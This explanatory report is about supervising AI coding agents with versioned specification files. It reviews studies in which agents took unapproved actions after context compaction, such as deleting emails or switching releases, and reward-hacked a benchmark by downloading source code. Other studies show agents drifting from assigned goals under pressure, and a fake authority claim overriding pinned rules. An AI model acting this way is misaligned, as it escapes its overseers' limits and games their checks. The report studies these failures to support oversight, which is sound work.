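# Checking AI agents against a written, versioned specification

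## What it means to keep an agent's objective outside the chat

Checking an AI agent against a written, versioned specification is a way to supervise work that people delegate to software. The person who wants the work writes a file stating what the agent has to achieve and how anyone could tell that it has done so. Every version of that file stays on record. When the agent delivers, a person or a program compares the result with the file and ignores the conversation that led to it. Programmers developed the practice for coding agents, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and most experience with it still comes from software.

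### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software, called the harness, lets it act. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is any operation the harness will carry out at the model's request, such as running a command, reading a file or searching the web. The harness supplies the model's files, tools and instructions, and runs the loop.

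Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a message without a tool call and control returns to the user. The loop itself doesn't test whether the task is finished. The closing message may report success, rightly or wrongly, or it may be a question.

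Between calls the model holds nothing of the task, so every request carries the chat history with it: the running record of user messages, agent messages and tool results from which the agent works. The prompt grows with each round until it runs up against the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. (Engineers count this in tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and the model's own output uses up part of the allowance.)

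When the history nears the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions, open bugs and implementation details and dropping repetitive tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose details that turn out to matter later. Codex used to produce a readable summary in much the same way. According to Bolin, it now receives a list from OpenAI's servers that includes an encrypted item, and users cannot read that item to see what remains of the original request.

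### Why a chat history is a poor record of an objective

In an invented example, a shop owner asks a coding agent for a button on the orders page that exports orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. The agent proposes including cancelled orders and offers an Excel version. The owner answers that Excel might be nice later and that dates should run day, month, year. The agent then reads through the code and finds an old comment in which a former developer wrote that exports should move to a nightly job. Twenty minutes later, the owner asks for the year first instead, because the accounting software needs it that way, and adds that cancelled orders should stay out. The agent confirms that it will export all active orders, with the year first in dates and Excel support to follow. The owner, thinking of the dates, replies "Great."

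The current objective is hard to determine from the chat history. The history contains two date formats, and only their order shows which one applies. The agent introduced the word "active"; the owner never asked for it. On a strict reading, it excludes every order the shop has already delivered, which is most of what an accountant wants to see. Excel has changed from a possibility to a commitment, and the owner's "great" could be read as agreeing to both changes. The remark about a nightly job was not an instruction, but it is in the same record as the instructions.

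Harnesses label chat entries to some extent. Codex gives each message in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of weight), so the model can tell the owner's words from the agent's. But no label marks a sentence as withdrawn, or as an idea that was never adopted.

Old statements also stay in the history. The provider can reuse earlier computation only if a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin explains that this is why, even when a setting changes, Codex adds a new message at the end where it can instead of editing the earlier one. Until compaction, then, the history is a faithful log of what everybody wrote. The agent has to interpret that log afresh at every call to work out the objective, and the log includes the agent's own paraphrases.

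### The specification and its terms

In this report, a specification is a file outside the chat that states a task's objective, acceptance criteria, constraints and stop conditions. Böckeler (2025) observed in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that some people already used "spec" for any detailed prompt, but a prompt is part of the chat history, where compaction can reword it. Böckeler also distinguishes specifications from a codebase's standing files, such as the AGENTS.md file that many coding agents read at the start of every session. Standing files apply to all work on the project, while a specification applies only to the tasks that create or change one piece of functionality.

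For the shop owner the file could look like this:

```
Objective
  The owner can export the orders page as a CSV file.
Acceptance criteria
  1. The file contains every order that the page's current
     filters show, except cancelled orders.
  2. Dates have the form 2026-10-07.
Constraints
  3. The existing JSON interface stays as it is.
Stop conditions
  4. Stop when 1 to 3 hold and all existing tests pass.
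  5. Stop after three hours of work, whatever the state.
  6. Stop if the same test fails five times in a row.
  7. Stop and ask if the export needs a database change.
```

An acceptance criterion is one statement about the output that a checker can judge as met or not met. The line about dates qualifies because anyone can check it by opening the file, but a line asking for a "convenient" export would not. The checker is the program, model or person that does the judging; the literature also calls it a grader, evaluator, verifier or judge. A stop condition is a written rule for when the agent must end its work, whether because it has succeeded, failed, used up its budget or needs a human decision. Without one, the work ends whenever the model produces a closing message.

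A version is the exact text of the file at one moment, which the team stores under an identifier and never alters afterwards. Programmers use version-control software such as Git for this. The same software can print a diff, a line-by-line list of the differences between two versions. Had the owner's change of mind about the dates gone into the file, the diff would be two lines long, with a minus for what went out and a plus for what came in:

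```
-  2. Dates have the form 07/10/2026.
+  2. Dates have the form 2026-10-07.
```

Drift is a growing departure of the agent's output or behaviour from a fixed version of the specification. The version has to be fixed because, if the agent edits the specification to match whatever it has built, the two will always agree, and comparing them won't show that both have changed. Writers on software often use "drift" to mean that documents slowly go out of date as the code changes.

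### Reminder and reference

One use of a file that holds the objective is to remind the agent what to do. The harness puts the text into the context window at the start and again after each compaction, so the objective reaches the model in its original wording. Anthropic recommends a similar technique, in which the agent writes notes to a file outside the context window and rereads them later. When its model Claude played Pokémon, the agent noted, for example, that it had trained for 1,234 steps and that its Pikachu had gained eight of a planned ten levels. After each context reset, it used its notes to continue where it had left off.

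Someone else can also judge the result against the file. This works even if the agent has never read it, just as a teacher can grade with a marking scheme the pupils haven't seen.

A text can work as a reminder but not as a reference, or the reverse. The Pokémon notes are a useful reminder, but they would make a weak reference because the agent wrote them. If it had misunderstood the target, the notes would have repeated the misunderstanding. Böckeler found the opposite while trying out one of the new tools. The agent's research notes described classes (units of code) that her project already contained, but the agent mistook the descriptions for new requirements and generated the classes again. The notes had failed as a reminder, but a reviewer who compared them with the code could still have spotted the duplicates.

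Evidence that a specification works as a reminder for an agent is weak evidence that it works as a reference for a checker, and vice versa. Researchers can test it as a reminder by comparing agents that have it in their context with agents that don't. To test it as a reference, they need to measure how often the checker judges correctly and whether the criteria capture what the person wanted. For example, an experiment in which specifications lead to better code doesn't show whether a checker would have caught the bad code.

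### Origins

Software teams wrote requirements documents long before AI agents existed. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) repeats the common complaint that after a few rounds of work these documents no longer match the product, nobody updates them, and the code becomes the only reliable account of what the system does. Piskala calls such documents advisory because developers read them and then write code they hope will match.

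Test-first programming made written requirements enforceable by machine. In test-driven development, the subject of a 2002 book by Kent Beck, the programmer writes a small automatic test before writing the code that has to pass it. Behaviour-driven development, which Dan North introduced in 2006, applies the idea to whole features through scenarios that a manager can read and a computer can run, such as "given an empty cart, when I add a widget, then the cart should contain one item". An advisory document can only serve as a reminder, but a test is a reference that the code must match for the build to pass.

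Coding agents brought the idea back in 2025 under the name spec-driven development. Its advocates contrasted it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a goal loosely and works with whatever code comes back. Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a specification-first workflow, was released in preview in July 2025, as Singh recalls in *One year of Kiro*. GitHub followed on 2 September with Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) argued that a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements, and that the user often discovers the wrong guesses only deep into the work. Some programmers saw little new in it. Piskala quotes one of them, Bryan Finster, who called it "just BDD with branding", referring to behaviour-driven development. Piskala largely agrees, but thinks it matters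 that agents now read the specifications and that tests can enforce them on every change.

### GitHub Spec Kit and the life of a specification

Spec Kit adds a set of commands to the user's own coding agent, and each stage produces a text file that GitHub describes as feeding the next. A project begins with a constitution, a short file of principles that hold for every change. The command "specify" then turns a few sentences from the user into a full specification of what to build and why. "Plan" adds the technology and architecture, "tasks" breaks the plan into small jobs, and "implement" carries them out. For larger features, GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* adds commands such as "clarify", which has the agent ask the user about anything vague, and "analyze", which checks the files for conflicts and gaps.

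A user can set many of the limits on an agent's work in a few sentences. In a sample request for a CSV export of orders, from GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project*, the user tells the agent to preserve the current filters and access rules, export only the rows that the signed-in user can see, and leave the JSON interface alone. But the agent writes the specification, and whatever it adds to those sentences is a proposal until the user has read it. GitHub therefore asks the user to verify as well as steer at every stage.

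During implementation, the agent consults these files to see what to build. A last command, "converge", compares the code with the specification, plan and tasks and adds new tasks for any gaps. The user alternates between "implement" and "converge" until the tool reports that the code has converged, which amounts to a stop condition. However, because the user runs "converge" inside a coding agent, the agent that built a feature may also be the one that approves it.

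The toolkit spread quickly, and in late May 2026 it had more than 106,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Stars measure interest, but they are weak evidence of whether the method works. A copy of the project's front page, GitHub's *Spec Kit*, announces version 1.0.0 one year after the first commit. Organisations can adapt the templates through presets, for instance to enforce a format that suits their compliance rules, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit takes off as antidote to piecemeal vibe coding* (2026).

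Tools differ in what happens to the file after the task is done. Böckeler distinguished three practices, and Piskala later defined them under the same names. In spec-first development, the file guides one task, and the team may then throw it away or let it go out of date. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the file and updates it whenever the software's behaviour changes, with tests that fail if the two no longer match. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and a machine regenerates the code. Engineers in the car industry already do this when they generate engine-control code from Simulink models.

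Böckeler judged Spec Kit to be spec-first, although GitHub spoke of living documents, because the tool created a new Git branch (a separate line of work) for every specification, which tied each one to a single change request. Branches are now optional, and GitHub lets each team choose whether to keep finished specifications as an unchanging record, maintain them as a living contract, or update them with discoveries from the code. Microsoft's IT organisation says it keeps its specifications under version control and updates them continuously, which would make its practice spec-anchored.

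A specification that keeps changing can still serve as a fixed reference if every check records which version it used. This matters most when people update the specification based on what they learn from the code. Suppose the shop owner's agent exports only active orders, and someone later edits the specification to match. The code now agrees with the newest version, and only a check against the older version shows that delivered orders are missing.

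## How a long conversation loses or alters the objective

An agent can stray from what its user asked for in at least four ways. It may commit to a guess before the user has finished explaining, lose a rule during compaction, imitate behaviour from earlier in its history, or break an instruction that is still in its context window. Researchers have tested all four, mostly in simulations. A file outside the chat helps more against some than others.

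### Guessing before the instructions are complete

People rarely describe a whole task in their first message. The shop owner didn't settle the date format until twenty minutes into the work. If a model has to answer before it has such details, it guesses them and then builds on its guesses.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues measured how much worse models perform when an instruction arrives over several turns. They took benchmark instructions that normally come in one message and split each into "shards", smaller instructions that together carry the same information. A simulated conversation then revealed at most one shard per turn. Across 15 models, the average score was 90% with the whole instruction at the start and 65% with the shards. The model had received the same information by the end either way, so the loss came from the order in which it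 arrived and from what the model had already written by then. Both strong and weak models became very unreliable, and a model that had gone wrong did not recover.

These were chat models from 2025 or earlier, without a coding agent's tools. An agent that runs tests may discover that its first guess was wrong, so the 25-point gap is a poor estimate for the agents of 2026. (A newer benchmark, SLUMP, puts coding agents in a similar position.)

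### Rules that a summary leaves out

Most of the recent research concerns compaction. One experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) is modelled on a reported incident. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds "don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies at first, but the harness then compacts the history into a summary that describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. Until then the user has no reason to suspect a problem, because the agent is still sorting the same inbox.

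The paper defines a side constraint as an instruction that governs how a task should proceed and stays in force over later turns. On one of its test sets, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the side constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the average over the whole suite was only 17%.

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then does what the rule forbade. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents do this, using nine scripted scenarios. Each starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with a stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke a rule in any episode. After one compaction, they broke the rule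 in 30% of episodes. Rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19%. Models that had never seen a rule carried out the request 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

In 81 of the compacted episodes, Chen had three judge models vote on whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents broke no rules in the 18 episodes where it had, and broke them in 40% of the other 63. Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, the violation rate was between 7% and 13% for all three models that acted on it. When GLM-5.1 worked from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the rule in 53% of cases, so its low violation rate came from its own summaries.

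Models mainly lost the rules they couldn't have guessed. For company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or an approved region for deployments, violations rose from 0% to 50%. For actions that models often refuse anyway because of their training, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points. Most of what people write into a specification is like the spending limit. A generally cautious agent still wouldn't know, for example, that the shop owner wants the JSON interface left alone.

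Chen's summaries were very short, however. When Chen varied the word limit, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words and 23% in summaries of up to 15. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit was tightened. A harness that allows long summaries is closer to the 300-word case.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues scripted the summaries themselves so that a summariser's choices would not affect the results. Five models continued four simulated jobs from the full history, from a summary that kept the limits on their authority, or from a summary that left those limits out. Unauthorised actions took effect in 87 of 100 runs when the summary left out the limits, and in none of the 100 runs under each of the other two conditions. In one job, repairing a failing online service, the summary without the limits still gave the goal and mentioned an earlier release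 that the agent could restore, but not that the release owner had to approve the switch. The agents made the switch without approval in all 25 runs.

The first two results show that shortening a history is harmless if the limits stay in it. The 87% rate comes from four jobs that Ying and colleagues picked because those jobs had produced many violations earlier. Over a wider set of ten jobs, the rate was 62%. Because the omission was deliberate, the 87% also doesn't measure how often real summaries lose a rule.

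Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured that loss using the instruction files of 20 real projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten the files through Claude Code's compaction command and told it to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did. Models from other families did no better in a single round.

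Those numbers look worse than they are. Each round halved the text, so after five rounds only about 3% of the text remained, compared with 10% of the rules. The researchers also cut off any output that ran over the limit before they counted the rules. An instruction file is dense with rules, whereas a chat history contains long stretches of tool output that a summariser can discard first. The result after one round is harder to discount, because the model had room to keep half the text and an explicit order to protect the rules, yet it kept them at about the same rate as everything else.

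### Why task scores barely move

Agents do not always get worse at their tasks when the harness compacts more often. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three long benchmarks and varied the point at which the harness compacts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting and only one or two at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with context windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers. It scored 0.38, compared with about 0.60 when compaction was less frequent.

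The rules, by contrast, were often lost. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Under three rules in the first message, the agent may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything other than an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of these rules were missing from the summary after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last one, so a rule that has been dropped cannot be recovered.

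Those averages combine models with very different results. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Opus also compacted less often, so the two GPT models account for more of the data on late compactions, which may explain part of the rise from one missing rule to two.

An agent's score can stay steady while its rules are lost because the two depend on different information. A coding agent's progress is saved on disk, so after a compaction it can reread its code, run the program and see what still fails. The goal of the benchmark also never changes. The three rules exist only in the first message, so the agent can't recover them by rereading the code. The score doesn't reflect their loss because it counts passed tests, and a copy of the original program would pass them too.

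Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which users steer the agent as it works. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when the harness compacted the history, and a second call to the model checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the shop owner's chat, the request for a CSV button would very probably survive a compaction. The instruction to keep cancelled orders out also describes the product, so it would have a good chance. The instruction not to touch the JSON interface would be at much greater risk of being lost.

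The studies disagree widely about how much survives:

| Study | What the model shortened | Rules still there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Context Compaction* | Agent histories with an added side constraint | 17% on average |
| Chen | Short scripted sessions | 88% at 300 words, 23% at 15 words |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Projects' instruction files, halved each round | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
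| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Long coding runs without a user | 69% after the first compaction, 36% after the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | Real sessions with a user | 81% after one compaction |

Much of the spread in results probably comes from differences in how much each experiment compressed the text and which models it used. *Lost in Context Compaction*, for example, mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows. The real sessions are the best guide to everyday use, though they come from a single harness and cover only one compaction each. More than a third of the prohibitions disappeared even in those sessions.

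### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The harness copies the rules into a store that compaction cannot change, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains them. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a history long enough to need compacting. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, such as a purchase below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the history.

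Some harnesses never compact the system message, the standing text at the top of the prompt, so a rule placed there does not need to be pinned. Chen measured no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, but a 50-point increase when the same rule was in a user message.

A harness has to find the rules before it can pin them. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that sorts every line of an agent's files by type and copies the rules unchanged. It kept 96% of the rules over five rounds, but a high score was almost guaranteed because the test counted only rules that the system's own classifier had identified. The classifier can miss rules that are worded as facts, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin", which forbids a whole class of prescriptions. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised 62% of safety rules worded this way and all of those worded as commands.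 When it was asked instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe, it recognised 90% of the rules worded as facts.

A specification that the harness reloads after each compaction is a form of pinning in which a person has already chosen what to pin. It protects only what that person thought to write down. It also raises the question of who may change a pinned rule. In Chen's tests, a chat message that falsely claimed the operator's authority overrode pinned rules in 17% of runs, and a warning attached to the rules lowered this only to 10%. Chen concludes that real updates have to come through a channel outside the text that the model reads.

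### Imitating earlier behaviour

An agent can also drift from its goal while the goal stays in its context, word for word. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system message set the goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions, and every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and from staff and investor emails that favoured the other goal without instructing it to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal falls below the share in a run without this pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

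The four models in the study were versions of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. When the system message only stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. A more emphatic message, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other, reduced drift in every case. With that message, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

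Outside pressure accounts for part of the drift. Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the context got longer. A language model writes continuations that fit the preceding text, so after a long record of buying low-emission stocks, another such purchase fits, regardless of the objective stated in the first paragraph.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models under the original pressure. Over 30 rounds, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to the profit goal, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the full history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten rounds. The system message still named profit as the goal.

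Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder variant, the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini again played the first part and the start of the second before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 recovered completely within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but left the old holdings unchanged, although their instructions covered the whole budget.

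Models that drift do not necessarily give the system message little weight. Qwen3-235B was among the worst at resisting inherited drift, yet in a separate test that put one goal in the system message and the opposite goal in a user message, it followed the system message more often than any other model outside the GPT family.

In the experiment most relevant to versioned objectives, a model continued from its own earlier work. After it had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system message to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet mostly did too. Editing a specification halfway through a run and relying on the harness to swap the text is much the same. Some models will keep following the old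 version because the whole history is consistent with it.

These results come from ten runs per condition in one artificial market, with models that their makers have since replaced. In a second simulation, agents ranked patients in an emergency room, and the results suggested that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the setting. This drift has already weakened greatly once between model generations, and may do so again.

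### Breaking an instruction that is still there

In the last group of failures, the agent breaks a rule that is in its context and that nobody has argued against. In Ying and colleagues' first six simulated jobs, agents with every rule in view took a forbidden action in 9% of the 300 runs where it was technically possible. They never did so in 250 runs of ten further jobs, so the rate depends a good deal on the job.

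Some of Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench agents downloaded the original program's source code or submitted a thin wrapper around that program. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by means that the task doesn't allow. It began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so lost rules can't explain how it started. Reward hacking may even cause the rules to be lost, because a summary that an agent writes in the middle of a forbidden shortcut may be less likely to restate the ban. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached compaction, yet most of its ProgramBench runs contained reward hacks.

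OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The persistence that lets such a model solve hard, open-ended problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of entire runs, and gave users more visibility and control. A clearer statement of the task cannot replace this monitoring.

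### What a file outside the chat can change

A file can prevent the losses from compaction if the harness puts it back into the context after each compaction. Storing it where the agent can find it isn't enough. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether this helped agents retain the rules, but an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

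A file helps prevent early guessing to the extent that the person finishes it before the agent starts. Laban and colleagues measured the 90% score with a complete instruction given at the outset. But people often find out what they want by looking at a first attempt. The file can't prevent the wrong guess then, but the user can correct the file and start a new session from it, leaving the guess behind. Restarting should also work against imitation, because a new session removes the record that the agent was imitating. Repeating the goal adds little in that case, since the goal was in the context all along. None of the experiments above tested such a restart, so this is an inference from how the failures arise. Explicit wording also helps. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal after a takeover only when told explicitly in the system message that the whole budget counted, including stocks it already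 held.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) provides weak evidence for keeping commitments outside the model. The agent plays a puzzle game while ordinary code stores its plan and holds the agent to the next step. Removing this store raised the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan from 0 to 100%. But without the store, the agent never saw the plan the test scored it against, so a high rate was to be expected. The result also comes from two usable runs of one game, and no agent in the project completed a level.

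When an agent breaks a rule that it has in front of it, the file can be used to detect the breach but not to prevent it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of projects' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness to stop the agent from breaking them. A checker that compares the result with the file can catch a changed JSON interface, but it needs a record of the agent's commands to tell whether the agent used the internet. If the rule was to wait for approval before deleting emails, checking the result is too late to prevent the deletion.

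## What the specification file contains

A checker can use an entry in the specification only if the wording makes clear what counts as a breach. A complete specification has the objective, acceptance criteria, constraints and stop conditions from the earlier example, plus a scope with exclusions and a version number. The invented example below has all six parts. In it, the shop owner now wants a tool that exports the customer table to a CSV file for an accountant.

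```
Customer export
Version 1 | 7 October 2026 | approved by the shop owner

Objective
  The accountant can analyse customers' spending in a
  spreadsheet without receiving their contact details.

The specification file has a scope section that lists what the project includes and excludes. For example, the scope may include a command-line tool that reads the table "customers" and writes a CSV file, and exclude other tables, other file formats, scheduled exports and the shop's website.

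Constraints
  A. Work on the test copy of the database, never the live one.
  B. Install no new software packages.
  C. Leave existing tests as they are.

The acceptance criteria for a customer export require one output file named `customers.csv`, whose first line is `customer_id,name,city,joined,total_spent`. The file must contain exactly the customers in the source table that are not marked as deleted, with no more than one row per customer. Dates must have the form 2026-10-07, and amounts must have two decimal places and no currency sign. Names must match the source table character for character, and the output must contain no email addresses. The export must leave the source table unchanged and take less than one minute for 50,000 customers.

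Stop conditions
  Success: stop when the checker has judged all ten criteria met.
  Budget: stop after three hours or 300 model calls.
  Failure: stop when the same criterion has failed five checks
  in a row.
  Human decision: stop and ask if two entries in this file
  conflict, or if the work needs a change to the database.
```

### What makes an entry usable

The objective states who will be able to do what once the work is finished. It matters most in cases that no criterion covers. Suppose the agent finds that some customers typed their phone number into the city field. None of the ten criteria forbids phone numbers, but the objective rules out contact details, so the agent has a reason to remove them or to ask. An objective like "Build an export tool" would give it no reason to do either.

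The file lists exclusions because an agent can meet every criterion and still do too much. For instance, adding an unrequested export button to the shop's website would violate none of the ten criteria. Agents also tend to act rather than do nothing. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four coding models reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to submit nothing. Each model still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. Mehta didn't test whether a written scope would have prevented these edits, but a written scope at least lets a reviewer reject extra work without arguing about what the owner meant.

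A constraint limits how the agent works, regardless of the result. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani gives the example of an agent that delivers code with a commented-out test, which a person merges by accident. The response is to add the rule "never comment out tests; delete them or fix them" to the project's standing instructions, and to have an automatic check search the changes before each commit for the usual signs of a skipped test. A vague rule such as "be careful with the tests" could not be checked this way. Osmani adds a constraint only after seeing a real failure. This keeps the list short, but it is a bad policy for rules whose first breach is irreversible, such as constraint A.

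Each acceptance criterion needs a yes-or-no answer and evidence to base it on. For most of the ten, the evidence is the CSV file. Criterion 9 needs more, because the CSV file doesn't show whether the export altered the source table. Somebody has to copy the table before the export and compare the copy with the table afterwards. Checkers can disagree about a vague criterion even when they have all the evidence. If criterion 7 read "names come out properly", one checker could reasonably accept a file in which "Weiß" has become "Weiss", and another could reasonably reject it.

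The version number identifies the exact text used in each check. Without it, a report that all criteria passed could refer to any version of the file.

### What happens when detail disappears

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, removed detail from specifications in stages and measured how much worse the results became. Each of the 51 tasks called for a class, a unit of code that holds data and offers several operations on it. The fullest specification explained every operation, named the data structures, covered unusual cases and gave worked examples. The second dropped the examples. The third replaced concrete instructions with general ones, such as "Publish positions" instead of "add to the job_listings list". The last kept only the names of the operations and their inputs.

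In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half the operations without seeing the other's work, and a script joined the halves. The scores are the average share of tests that the finished class passed.

| Description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with worked examples | 89% | 58% |
| Without examples | 78% | 43% |
| General phrases only | 66% | 37% |
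| Names and inputs only | 56% | 25% |

The halves often failed to fit because one stored its records as a list and the other tried to look them up in a dictionary, a structure that finds each record by a key. Chacón Sartori had caused this clash by telling one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The single agent also saw the part of the class that sets up its data, which the pair did not. In a follow-up where every agent saw that part, the pair still scored 16 points lower on average. Chacón Sartori takes this as a sign that the planted preferences don't explain the gap, but the agents still had those preferences in the follow-up, so the result can't rule them out. The single-agent results avoid this problem, and they show that losing detail was enough to lower the score by a third of the tests. Both models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are old, and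 newer ones may guess missing details better.

Chacón Sartori puts most weight on naming the data structures. In the table, though, the pair's largest single loss comes from dropping the worked examples, 15 points, and with Haiku it was 24. An example settles many small questions at once. For the customer export, it could be one row of the source table and the line it should turn into:

```
  4711 | Weiß, Anna | anna@example.com | Graz | 7 Oct 2026 | 1249.5
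  4711,"Weiß, Anna",Graz,2026-10-07,1249.50
```

Chacón Sartori also tried to repair the damage. A third agent received two clashing halves, both written from names and inputs alone, and had to combine them. With the same bare description it reached 53%, and with the full one 89%. An automatic report of where the halves clashed added nothing to the 53% and lowered the 89% to 82%. It identified the disagreements, but only the specification could resolve them. (An agent with the full description may simply have rewritten the class, since one agent working alone from that description scored 88%.)

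Successive sessions of one agent are in a similar position to the pair, because each starts with no memory of earlier choices. A later session can at least read the earlier code.

### Four forms of the same criterion

A team can write a criterion as a plain sentence, a structured requirement, an executable test or a formal property. Here is criterion 8 in each form:

| Form | Criterion 8 | What it can express | How reliably a checker can judge it |
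|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | No email addresses in the output. | Anything a person can put into words | Readers may disagree about unusual cases |
| Structured requirement | Given a customer with an email address, when the tool exports the table, then the file does not contain that address. | Behaviour under stated conditions | Fewer disagreements, because the conditions are explicit |
| Executable test | A script exports a sample table and searches the file for anything shaped like an email address. | Whatever a program can measure | Normally the same verdict every time, but only for that sample and that pattern |
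| Formal property | For every table T, no field of export(T) contains a member of E, the set of email addresses. | Whatever has a mathematical definition | A proof covers every possible table, provided the definitions are right |

Moving a criterion from one form to another can change what it covers. The structured version above forbids only the address on record for that customer, so a second address in the name field would slip through. The script might be two lines of Python:

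```
text = export(sample_table)
assert re.search(r"\S+@\S+\.\S+", text) is None
```

It would catch the second address if the sample contained such a customer, but it would miss "anna at example dot com" and reject a yoga studio called Yog@Home.Graz.

The sentences in a specification may not match its tests, even when the writer works from those tests. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had a language model write specifications for 5,600 programming requests from the original developers' tests. Models from three families then compared each specification with its tests, and about a quarter of the specifications needed rewriting before all three accepted them. A shop owner who writes the sentences first and leaves the tests to an agent should also expect mismatches, and has no other readers to find them.

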